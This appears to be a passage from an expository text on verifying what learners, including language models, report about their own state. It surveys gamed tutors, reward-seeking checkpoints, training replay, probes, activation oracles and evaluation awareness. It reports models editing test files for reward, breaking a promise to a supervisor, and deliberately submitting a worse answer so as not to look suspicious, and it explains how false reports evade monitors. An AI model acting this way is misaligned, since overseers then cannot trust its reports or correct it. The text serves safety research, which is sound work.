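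To guard against guessing, the program credited a student with a skill only for answers that were right on the first try. But it eventually ran out of problems and repeated old ones, and teachers sometimes moved slow students on so that they wouldn't fall too far behind. Baker and colleagues point out that a patient student could therefore reach the next lesson without learning anything. The stopping rule failed even though nobody had to claim mastery outright.

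Their data are evidence against boredom as the motive, because the students who gamed most were off task in other ways about as often as everyone else. They suggest that these students may have cared more about finishing the work than about learning, or may have given up on problems they expected to fail.

A small recent study also suggests that gaming isn't just laziness. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, recorded ten university students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems. While gaming, the students often spoke at greater length and were more likely to notice their errors, but they planned less. They also cite earlier work in which features of the software, such as abstract hints, explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as the students'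 own traits. So whether learners respond honestly may depend more on the teacher's design than on their own character.

Supervision also changes the behaviour, but not for long. Baker, in *Gaming the System*, recalls that in the laboratory, a colleague's students stopped gaming when she told them to. In real classrooms, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

One student's gaming can also affect how others are taught, because tutoring programs often fit their model of learners to everyone's data. In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) added simulated gaming to the records of two mathematics tutors, trained three kinds of learner model on the altered records and tested them on clean ones. They measured AUC, or how reliably a model ranks answers that turn out right above those that turn out wrong.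 Random guessing lowered AUC by 15.2% on average. Hint abuse lowered it by only 1.83%, and working through the options in order had almost no effect.

The small changes in AUC don't rule out harm to students who game the system, because AUC measures predictions for students in general and the study didn't test what happens to the estimate of the student who is gaming. The study warns that a program may take a student who abuses hints to have mastered the material and assign work that is too hard, while a student who guesses at random may get work that is too easy. The structured kinds of gaming may have done little damage to AUC partly because the models fitted them as normal learning.

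#### Models that side with their grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a language model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn to do the task, or just to produce what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, the model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about the grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. In the other, these preferences are swapped. If each copy then does what its documents say the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking in the paper's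 sense. The researchers instil the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a single OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The preferences concerned neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints chose the grader's preferred style more than earlier ones did. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other authorities, such as users and developers, how much the checkpoints favored one over the other changed comparatively little during training.

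Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it received any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

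Training that rewards cheating strengthens a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred coding style. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks where any solution that passed the tests earned a reward, and both learned to edit the test files. The average shift rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence is limited because the trend over training comes from a single run, most of the tasks were short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. None of these models misreported its own parameters to a teacher, either. But the promise was a false report about what the model would do next, and whether the model kept it depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. If a teacher relies on exams, a good answer may therefore reflect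 what the model predicts the examiner will reward rather than how it will behave elsewhere.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a case that comes closer to misreporting an ability. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

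More lessons of the same kind may not correct such a learner, because if it predicts the grader's preferences well, it gets full marks and there is nothing to penalise. The learner at (2, −1) was in a similar position when the teacher kept showing it example a, the only one it already got right.

### Lies, mistakes and flattering selection

The formulas above don't depend on why a report is false. If a learner reports a prediction of 0 as 0.5, the label-writing teacher misses by the same amount whether the learner rounded or lied. The reason matters once the teacher takes many readings.

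Random errors in the reading tend to cancel out. If they average zero, the learner's predictions with the label-writing teacher scatter around the target's answer instead of settling away from it. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (2018) similarly proves that a class still converges at an exponential rate when the teacher sees each student's parameters with a random error added, provided the errors stay below a small bound. A learner that chooses its own offset, the difference between its reported and actual states, has no reason to stay within that bound and can point the offset in the same direction every time.

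Readings can be too favourable even when nobody lies and the errors are random, because the teacher selects among the readings. Suppose a student's true level is 85%, the pass mark is 90%, and each exam score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The student has about a 16% chance of passing any one exam. If the teacher keeps examining until the student passes, the chance of a pass within ten exams is about 82%, even if the student learns nothing in between. Similarly, when a teacher tests many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, that score tends to be too high.

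Selection over a long training run can produce a learner that systematically misleads its teacher, even if nobody wants a dishonest learner. Wherever the grader is wrong, a model that follows the grader scores higher than one that does what the developers intended, so training favours it. Students who game a tutor are also hard to classify, since they may only want to get to the next problem and not care what the program infers about them.

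Averaging more readings reduces random error, and a new exam that wasn't used in the selection removes the bias from choosing the best score. Neither helps if the learner answers every exam from the same invented parameters.

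## Checking a reported state

Averaging can't expose a lie that the learner repeats consistently, but a teacher can test a report in other ways. The method that requires the least extra work uses lessons the teacher is already giving.

### Predicting the next report

A teacher that knows the update rule can calculate how each lesson should change the reported state, then compare the result with the next report. The active teacher in Liu and colleagues' black-box paper already runs such a simulation, called the virtual learner, but uses it to reduce the number of exams.

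Suppose the learner reports (0, −10) in every round to avoid lessons on its first parameter. At a learning rate of 0.5, the first lesson on b should raise the second parameter by 5.5, half its error of 11, to −4.5. When the learner reports −10 again, the teacher can detect that something is wrong.

This check requires one simulated update per round, but it tests only whether each report follows from the previous one. The learner that reported (2, 0), then (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.75) passes because its reports come from simulating a learner that started at (2, 0) and received the same lessons.

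With the square loss, however, the lessons wear this pretence down. Let w be the actual parameters, r the reported ones and δ = r − w the offset. After an example x with label y,

new w = w − η(⟨w, x⟩ − y) · x
new r = r − η(⟨r, x⟩ − y) · x

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the label:

new δ = δ − η⟨δ, x⟩ · x = (I − ηxxᵀ)δ

I is the identity matrix, and xxᵀ picks out the part of δ that lies along x. Each lesson multiplies that part by 1 − η‖x‖² and leaves the rest unchanged. If η‖x‖² is between 0 and 2, the offset shrinks in every direction the teacher teaches. This is why a single opening exam can be enough for a square-loss learner that shares the teacher's features.

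The learner that tricked a label-writing teacher into choosing the label −10 is an example. It reported a prediction of 3.33 when its actual prediction was 0. The target's answer was 2, and η‖x‖² was 0.1. The lesson moved the pretend learner's prediction from 3.33 to 2 and the real learner's from 0 to −1, so the offset between them fell from 3.33 to 3. If the teacher now repeats the example with its true label, the pretend learner's prediction stays at 2 and the offset shrinks by 10% per lesson. After 22 more lessons, the offset is just under 0.3 and the real learner's prediction has risen to 1.7.

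This works only if the teacher continues after the first lesson. The reported prediction already equals the target's answer by then, so a teacher that stops when the two match leaves the learner at −1.

The offset also persists in any direction the lessons don't cover. A learner at (0, 0) that reports (2, 0) has an offset of (2, 0), which is at right angles to b, so lessons on b never change it. One lesson on c would cut its squared length from 4 to 2.08.

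#### Where the prediction can go wrong

The teacher needs to know the learning rate from a source other than the learner, because a dishonest learner can fake the results of the second exam that would reveal the rate. Suppose the learner has one parameter, which starts at 0 and has a target of 2, and the teacher shows x = 1 in every lesson. The learner's real learning rate is 0.1, but it simulates a rate of 0.5. After four lessons, it reports 1.88 but is actually at 0.69, so the offset between its reported and actual states has grown from 0 to 1.19.

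An honest learner can also fail the check, because forgetting moves it away from the prediction. The teacher therefore has to tolerate some discrepancy, which a liar can exploit. If η‖x‖² is 0.1 and the teacher accepts discrepancies of up to 0.05, a learner that adds 0.05 to its reported answer in every round can sustain an offset of 0.5, because each lesson removes only a tenth of it. Averaging the discrepancies over many rounds would expose this, since random forgetting averages out to about zero. But it would also flag an honest learner whose forgetting is always in the same direction, for example towards zero.

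Whether the offset shrinks, and how fast, also depends on the loss. With the hinge loss, the gap between two simulated learners can grow, as in the earlier example at 0.99 and 1.01. With the logistic loss, it shrinks at ordinary learning rates, but sometimes very slowly. For example, if a learner's output on x = 1 with the label +1 is 5 but it reports 10, a lesson on that example at a learning rate of 0.5 closes the gap by only about 0.003.

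### Extra exam questions

Once an exam has as many independent questions as the learner has parameters, each further question gives the teacher one prediction to test.

The learner at (2, −1) could appear to be at the target, (2, 1), by answering 3 to the question (1, 1) and 4 to the question (1, 2). If the teacher also asks (2, 1), a learner at the target would answer 5. A learner that improvised its first two answers may get this one wrong, or may slip and give its true answer, 3, but one that calculates every answer from the target will also say 5.

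Extra questions therefore test whether the answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. One or two are still worth asking, because they also reveal problems that don't involve lying. Suppose the learner at (2, −1) answers truthfully, but its outputs all include a constant 1 that the teacher doesn't know about. From the answers 2 and 1, the teacher concludes that the learner is at (3, −1) and predicts 5 for the third answer. The learner answers 4, so the teacher finds out before teaching anything that its model of the learner is wrong.

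### Questions that look like ordinary use

A learner that keeps a false set of parameters for exams has to distinguish exam questions from its everyday work. If the two look alike, it must either answer some exam questions truthfully or give false answers in its work.

The teacher can mix questions into the learner's work or compare its reports with a log of its past answers. Neither check requires correct labels. A learner at (0, 0) that reports (2, 0) will answer 0 when asked about a during its work, but its report implies an answer of 2, so one such answer is enough to reveal the offset along a.

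If the learner answers from the pretend parameters everywhere, those answers are in practice its own, at least until it finds out that the teacher has gone.

The number of answers the teacher needs depends on how often the report and the behaviour disagree. If they disagree on 1% of ordinary questions, a random sample of 300 will include a disagreement 95% of the time. If they disagree on one question in a million, the teacher would need about three million answers for the same chance of finding one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside provider. Random spot checks can measure the classifier's accuracy on typical customers, but they will miss bad behaviour on rare inputs.

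Disguise is harder with a capable language model, which may notice small differences between a test and real use.

### Teaching every direction with true labels

A builder can also limit the damage from a false report, even if no one detects it. With the square loss, exact labels and η‖x‖² below 2, a false report can only stall learning, and the builder can remedy this by reserving some lessons for a fixed rotation that covers every direction.

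Suppose the teacher with the pool of a, b and c shows a, then an example chosen based on the report, then b, then another example chosen based on the report. Working through every possible choice shows that the squared distance to the target falls by at least 71% in every four lessons, whatever the learner reports.

This protection has only a small drawback. The table gives the squared distance after four lessons for a learner that starts at (0, 0), where the squared distance is 5. The dishonest learner simulates a learner that started at (2, 0).

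| Schedule | Honest learner | Dishonest learner |
|---|---|---|
| Every example chosen from the report | 0.03 | 4.00 |
| Half from the report, half from the rotation | 0.07 | 1.02 |
| Rotation only | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The rotation shrinks the offset along with the distance to the target, because both follow the same formula. If a learner keeps passing the predict-and-compare check, its report will be nearly true after enough rotations. The teacher should set the number of rotations in advance, based on the furthest the learner could plausibly be from the target, so that the stopping rule doesn't depend on the report either.

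A large neural network has billions of directions, too many to cover. A builder can rotate through topics or skills instead, but the guarantee no longer applies.

A more basic problem is that the formula for the shrinking offset holds only if the learner carries out the update. If the learner at −1, which reported 2, ignores the 22 corrective lessons, its report stays at 2, exactly as the teacher predicts, and the offset stays at 3.

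### Replaying the training

When the learner is a program on someone else's computer, the teacher can demand evidence that the updates took place. In Jia, Yaghini and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves checkpoints of the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This is predict-and-compare again, with the full parameters instead of a report. One intended use is distributed training, in which a model's owner sends batches of data to remote workers that may be faulty or dishonest.

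Hardware introduces small numerical differences, so the verifier can't expect an exact match. It also repeats only some of the steps, to save computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, 2022) found that both compromises let a cheat produce an acceptable log with much less work than honest training. Their team includes everyone who wrote the original paper. They conclude that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how deep networks train.

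Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, add tests that need little enough compute to run on every part of a training record. One test works because language models tend to overfit briefly to data they were just trained on. For each batch, the verifier measures how much lower the model's loss is on that batch than on held-out text. If the trainer used the batch when it claims, this gap is largest at the next checkpoint. Checkpoints the trainer faked by averaging two real ones don't show this pattern.

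They also have the trainer derive its random seed from the dataset. Changing a single data point then changes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the trainer can't design data that lead to a result it has already chosen. In tests on GPT-2 and on models of up to a billion parameters, the new checks added as little as 1.3% to the training computation, not counting any retraining of suspicious segments.

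Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small amounts of undeclared extra data. It also doesn't apply to online or reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. The data in iterative teaching isn't known in advance either, because each example depends on the learner's state. But the teacher supplies the examples, so a remote learner can't design convenient ones. The teacher only has to verify that the learner trained on those examples and nothing else.

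#### Newer systems

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address the undeclared data. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after every update, linking each update to the next. It also replays a random 1% of the updates. On language models of up to 2 billion parameters, it detected added data that the memorisation test missed. It lengthened the training of the largest model by at most 19%.

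Replaying 1% of updates works well against sustained cheating but poorly against a single false update. A trainer that makes 300 false updates has about a 5% chance that the system replays none of them. With 100 false updates the chance is 37%, and with one it is 99%. The fast version of the system also depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with a checking program that runs on the trainer's own machine, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is dishonest.

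Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, focus on setting the tolerance for hardware differences. They replay honest training on ten kinds of graphics processor and base the tolerance on how far the gradients differ. A provider who fine-tunes a model for a client must commit to its checkpoints before intervals are chosen at random for a committee to replay. If any interval fails, the provider loses its deposit. The scheme adds 14.3% to the computation.

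In honest runs, up to 0.433% of steps exceeded the original tolerance. At that rate, if failures were independent, an honest provider would have about a 35% chance of failing at least once in an audit of 100 steps. The deployed version triples the tolerance, which makes false accusations rarer but permits larger deviations by a dishonest provider. Even so, no attack succeeded in the tests, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. The scheme covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, and it assumes that most of the committee is honest.

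Su and colleagues also explain why good benchmark scores are no substitute for replay. A provider can skip part of the work, or alter a few chosen answers, and still return a model with normal scores.

Cryptographic proofs need neither a tolerance nor sampling. The trainer attaches a proof that it carried out the declared calculation, and anyone can check it within seconds without seeing the data or the parameters. But producing the proof is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A course of 1,000 lessons would need around 50 hours of proving. Faster alternatives require more trust. Secure hardware requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and giving the same job to several providers works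 only if at least one of them is honest.

### Who carries out the update

Developers who train their own model run the optimiser, the program that calculates and applies each update. They don't need a report because they have the parameters before and after every step. The model can't skip an update or present different parameters, so the offset is zero.

A teacher with a remote learner needs replay or proof to get close to this position. It must also make sure that the model answering questions later is the one that was trained. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider may quietly serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises. Proofs can also cover a model's answers, but proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes.

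A teacher can't save a human learner's state or replay a lesson on them. The teacher also has only a rough model of how people update, so the predict-and-compare check is weak. A student who ignored the lesson can pass it by working out what an attentive student would say. Watching what the student does outside exams is probably the most informative check.

Even complete and honest access to a network's parameters isn't enough to determine how it will behave. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some kinds of model a dishonest trainer can plant a behaviour that no efficient test of the full weights can reveal. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that such results assume that someone constructs the weights, so they may not apply to behaviour that comes from ordinary fine-tuning on bad data.

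Inspecting weights is also difficult in practice. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes methods that look for statistical differences between the weights of tampered and clean models. Khilar quotes the programme's conclusion that this analysis works best on smaller models when clean models are available for comparison, and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". A developer who can read every parameter therefore still needs exams, or probes and other tools that interpret the network's activations.

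### The checks side by side

| Check | What it detects or prevents | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next report | Reports that don't follow from earlier ones | A simulated pretend learner, in directions the lessons leave out | One simulated update per round |
| Extra exam questions | Improvised answers and a wrong model of the learner | Answers from one invented state | One answer per question |
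| Questions that look like ordinary use | Different answers in exams and at work | Rare inputs, and learners that recognise the test | Collecting and comparing everyday answers |
| True labels in every direction | Steering and avoided material, with the square loss | Updates that the learner doesn't carry out | Somewhat slower teaching of honest learners |
| Replay of random updates | Sustained skipping or altering of updates | Isolated false updates, and deviations within the tolerance | 14% to 19% more computation or time in the 2026 systems |
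| Cryptographic proof | Any departure from the declared update | A later switch to another model, unless its answers carry proofs too | About 1,000 times the time of a fine-tuning step |
| Inspection of the weights | Some traces of tampering, mainly in small models | Well-hidden planted behaviour | Access to the weights, and usually clean models for comparison |

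## Reading the state of a large neural network

Reading a linear learner's parameters is enough to know the rule it follows, because w shows how much each feature adds to the answer. A large network's parameters, usually called its weights, also determine all its answers, but reading them doesn't reveal the rule those answers follow.

### Why the weights are not the hypothesis

Suppose a small network has one input and two hidden units, and computes

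f(x) = 1 · tanh(2x) + 3 · tanh(x)

where tanh is an S-shaped function. Its weights, unit by unit, are (2, 1) and (1, 3). If the two units swap places, the list changes from (2, 1, 1, 3) to (1, 3, 2, 1), but every answer stays the same. Reversing the signs of both weights of one unit changes nothing either, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). With eight hidden units, more than ten million different lists of weights give the same function.

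The squared distance between the two lists is 10, so an omniscient teacher would keep correcting a learner that already gives every right answer.

A useful reading therefore has to describe the function the network computes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether a language model can work out that function from the weights. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In most of the networks they planted one unusual relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. They gave the weights to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. When they shuffled the hidden units of two networks and reversed half the signs, Astra still found the same relationships, at almost the same strength.

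Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found the relationship between two laboratory values in only one attempt out of three. When it failed, it calculated how the network behaves around one typical patient and assumed the same pattern held for everyone. With a calculator that could run the network, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the calculator returned only the network's predictions and hid the weights.

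For these networks, an exam was therefore as good as complete access. But each simulated patient has only about 20 characteristics, so a program can explore the possibilities fairly thoroughly. Nobody can do that for all the texts a language model might receive. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with a language model of 270 million parameters that tended to flatter its users. Using the weights alone, Astra failed to identify the flattering model in all four attempts. With a tool for examining attention (which parts of a text a model draws on), Astra identified it in all three pairs.

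### The current error

The crudest reading of a large network is how wrong its answers are. The teacher in Zhang and colleagues' work on transformers looks for the sequences with the largest

‖f(S) − f*(S)‖

where f(S) is the network's output on sequence S and f*(S) is the correct output in the training data. This is the greedy rule for the square loss, carried over to a transformer. It leaves out how far a lesson on S would move the network, which the linear formula captured with ‖x‖², so it works best when that varies little between sequences.

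Zhang and colleagues train language models on all the data in the first of five passes and then on only the 70% with the highest loss. For the vision model, the subset instead grows during training.

| Model | Minutes with all the data | Minutes with selection | Score with all the data | Score with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 246 | 213 | 42.96 | 43.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 204 | 180 | 69.13 | 71.26 |
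| Gemma-7B | 228 | 201 | 75.23 | 77.74 |
| Vision model, from scratch | 1,234 | 980 | 92.2 | 92.3 |

The scores are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except in the last row, where they are for image classification. Training the language models took 24% fewer examples in total but only 12% to 13% less time, probably because choosing which examples to keep used up part of the saving. *Nonparametric Teaching for Graph Property Learners* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier applied the same rule to networks that predict properties of graphs, such as the solubility of molecules, and cut their training time by 31% to 47%.

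Any method that skips examples saves time, so these figures don't show what the reading contributes. A further test on the vision model does show this, because it includes a random subset for comparison. The three subsets in this table follow the same schedule.

| Training examples | Minutes | Classification | Segmentation | Depth estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,234 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
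| Random subset | 966 | 88.6 | 45.3 | 49.6 |
| Subset favouring high loss | 995 | 92.1 | 52.2 | 58.8 |
| Only the highest losses | 972 | 91.8 | 49.5 | 57.3 |

The random subset saved slightly more time than the others but lost accuracy on all three tasks. The time saving therefore comes from using a subset, and the reading prevents most or all of the accuracy loss that would otherwise come with it.

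Favouring examples with high losses while keeping some randomness worked better than always choosing those with the highest losses, possibly because another network had produced the labels for segmentation and depth, so some of the highest losses may have come from wrong labels. How often the teacher updates its selection also matters. Updating it at fixed intervals raised classification accuracy to 93.2 but took 1,301 minutes, longer than training on all the data.

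The learner has little opportunity to distort this reading, because the training program calculates the error from the network's answers, and a network that answered wrongly on purpose would only get more lessons on those examples. Wrong labels can distort the reading. So can the training process, because a network may memorise an example and show a low error without having learned the skill. Even an accurate error shows only that the network is wrong, and two networks with the same errors on the training data can behave differently on other data.

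### Probes

A probe tests for one property in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the network processes a text. To build one for deception, a researcher runs the network on texts labeled honest or deceptive, records the activations h at one layer and trains a linear classifier with weight vector v on them. For a new text, the probe calculates ⟨v, h⟩ and compares it with a threshold. In the simplest version, v is the average activation on the deceptive texts minus the average on the honest ones.

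A probe detects whatever distinguishes the two sets of texts it was trained on, which may not be what their labels describe. A good test uses texts that differ from the training set in every respect except the labeled property. Researchers usually report the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A perfect score can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) reached an AUC of 1 on the other two. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

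More varied training data helps probes work on new styles of text. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes trained in the standard way were fragile on Google's Gemma 3 models and seemed to get worse as the models got larger. After training on several styles of text, the probes reached an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen, for both a 4-billion and a 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the problem.

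A probe can also be mislabeled. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), some probes that their developers present as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies. This matters to a teacher because a learner can mislead using only true statements.

Most known probe errors thus come from the probes themselves, and a builder can find many of them by testing on new kinds of text. A probe that passes these tests can still become inaccurate later, since the learner's activations change as it learns.

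### Activation oracles

A probe answers one question, which its builder has to choose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to read. It works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the learner on a text and records its activations at one layer.
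2. The researcher writes a question for the oracle, preceded by one placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder. The result is h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, so the added part is always as long as h.
4. The oracle answers the question in words.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model has received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations.

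Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to withhold information. In one test, each of 20 models gave clues to a hidden word but never output the word. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another, the models followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

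#### When an oracle makes things up

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles' answers often contain invented details or are too vague to be proved wrong. They also note that an oracle can reconstruct the text from the activations and base its answer on that, in which case the teacher learns nothing it couldn't have learned by reading the text.

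To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions improved the oracle more than any other single change they made. Together, their changes raised its chance-adjusted score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, but the oracle still often invented details.

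A teacher can reduce the problem by asking the same question several times. In a hidden-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only the answers that at least eight attempts agreed on. Those answers were right 94.3% of the time but covered only 19.4% of cases.

Yes-or-no questions need a different correction, because some oracles output "no" for almost everything. One oracle's answers about whether a model was being sycophantic were right only half the time, but the difference in strength between its "yes" and its "no" still distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUC of 0.83.

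#### A blind spot for a familiar word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the learner it will read can make the oracle worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, each to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They trained an oracle on the activations of each copy, following Karvonen and colleagues' method.

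An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B found the hidden word 94% of the time in models that gave clues and had trained only on the word game. This is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues report, but the models and prompts were different. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word found it 71% of the time, while those trained on a model with the same hidden word found it only 35% of the time. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

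A probe on the oracle's activations could still identify the word far more often than chance. Removing the fine-tuning from only the oracle's middle layers partly restored its ability to say the word. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle's training changed what it reports rather than what it represents.

They don't identify the exact mechanism. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore traces of the hidden word because they were present throughout its training but were never the right answer to a question. If so, a teacher that keeps retraining its oracle to follow the learner could train the oracle to ignore whatever is constant about that learner. Also keeping an oracle trained on the original model would be a sensible precaution. The evidence comes from one base model and five words. For models trained to refuse outright, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another.

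A blind spot in the oracle makes the reading false even though the learner has hidden nothing. Probes can also be wrong, so agreement between a probe and an oracle is useful but not conclusive. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the learners' hidden words almost perfectly, but examples from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both training and testing, so the probes may have recognised the copy rather than the word.

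### Asking the network about itself

A network can also report on its own behaviour, and a teacher needs to know whether those reports stay true as the lessons change the network.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this with explanations they could check. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: A", and asked the model how its answer would change without the hint. They then removed the hint and asked again to see whether the explanation was right. They used the same method to see whether the model judged a story more kindly when the user told it in the first person, and whether its refusals depended on the user's stated role.

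They then trained the model on correct explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing its answers. Its answers still changed somewhat, so some of those explanations became out of date. When the correct explanation had changed, the model gave the new one 79% of the time for hints, 82% for stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its answers changed more, and its explanations fitted its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

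The model's explanations seem to follow its behaviour only if the training examples stay close enough to what it currently does. When Guo and colleagues deliberately made some of the examples wrong, the explanations followed the model's behaviour if at least 70% of the examples were right, but became unreliable at 60%. That threshold may apply only to random errors. Qwen trained on explanations from a different model, Llama, still described itself better than it described either original model, even though only 53% of those explanations matched Qwen's original ones. Its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

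The model could also explain new behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to invented nonsense questions without teaching it to explain them, and it explained those answers correctly 90.5% of the time. Its explanations also reflected changes caused by more ordinary training, such as training on warm-toned conversations, which made it more sycophantic.

This is the most direct evidence that a report from a large network can stay true while the network learns, but the conditions were favourable. Each model learned one narrow task, and the question named the feature of the prompt to consider, which a teacher would often have to discover first. Training also rewarded the right explanation and gave the model no reason to hide anything. A dishonest learner could falsify self-explanation more easily than any of the other readings.

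### When training makes a behaviour harder to read

Researchers often test reading tools on models they have fine-tuned to have a known quirk. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way a model acquired its quirk affects how easy it is to find. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They instilled each quirk in seven ways, including training on example conversations, on invented documents, and on pairs of answers marked better and worse. They adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often.

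Some models were still harder to read than others. An activation oracle, together with a language model that interpreted its answers, identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. The figure was 10.8% when the preference pairs were part of the model's original training instead of a later addition. Including the pairs in the original training is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

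The oracle also identified quirks less often in distilled models. Models that had picked up a quirk from another model's answers showed it about as often as that model did, but the oracle identified it only 16.3% of the time. The average was 5.6% when the other model had learned from preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style that leaves an extra trace, which a distilled model doesn't inherit. A teacher that uses distillation may therefore find its learner's state harder to read.

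In these cases the training process affects the reading, even though the learner isn't hiding anything and the tool is the same. A teacher can't assume that a tool will work on one model because it worked on another, or that a behaviour is absent because the tool didn't find it. The teacher also can't rely on a list of training methods that produce readable models, because the methods' ranking changed with the quirk and the base model.

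The tools generally did better when they could compare the model with a copy from before it acquired the quirk. Outside auditors often have no such copy, but a teacher can save one before the first lesson. The experiments tested harmless quirks in models of about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger models or more serious behaviour.

### An unstated belief about being tested

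To find out whether a language model has noticed that it is being tested, developers usually look for mentions of it in the model's written reasoning. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

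Researchers have not settled how much a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening this belief changed how safely the model behaved. They also cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning had at most a small effect on its answers.

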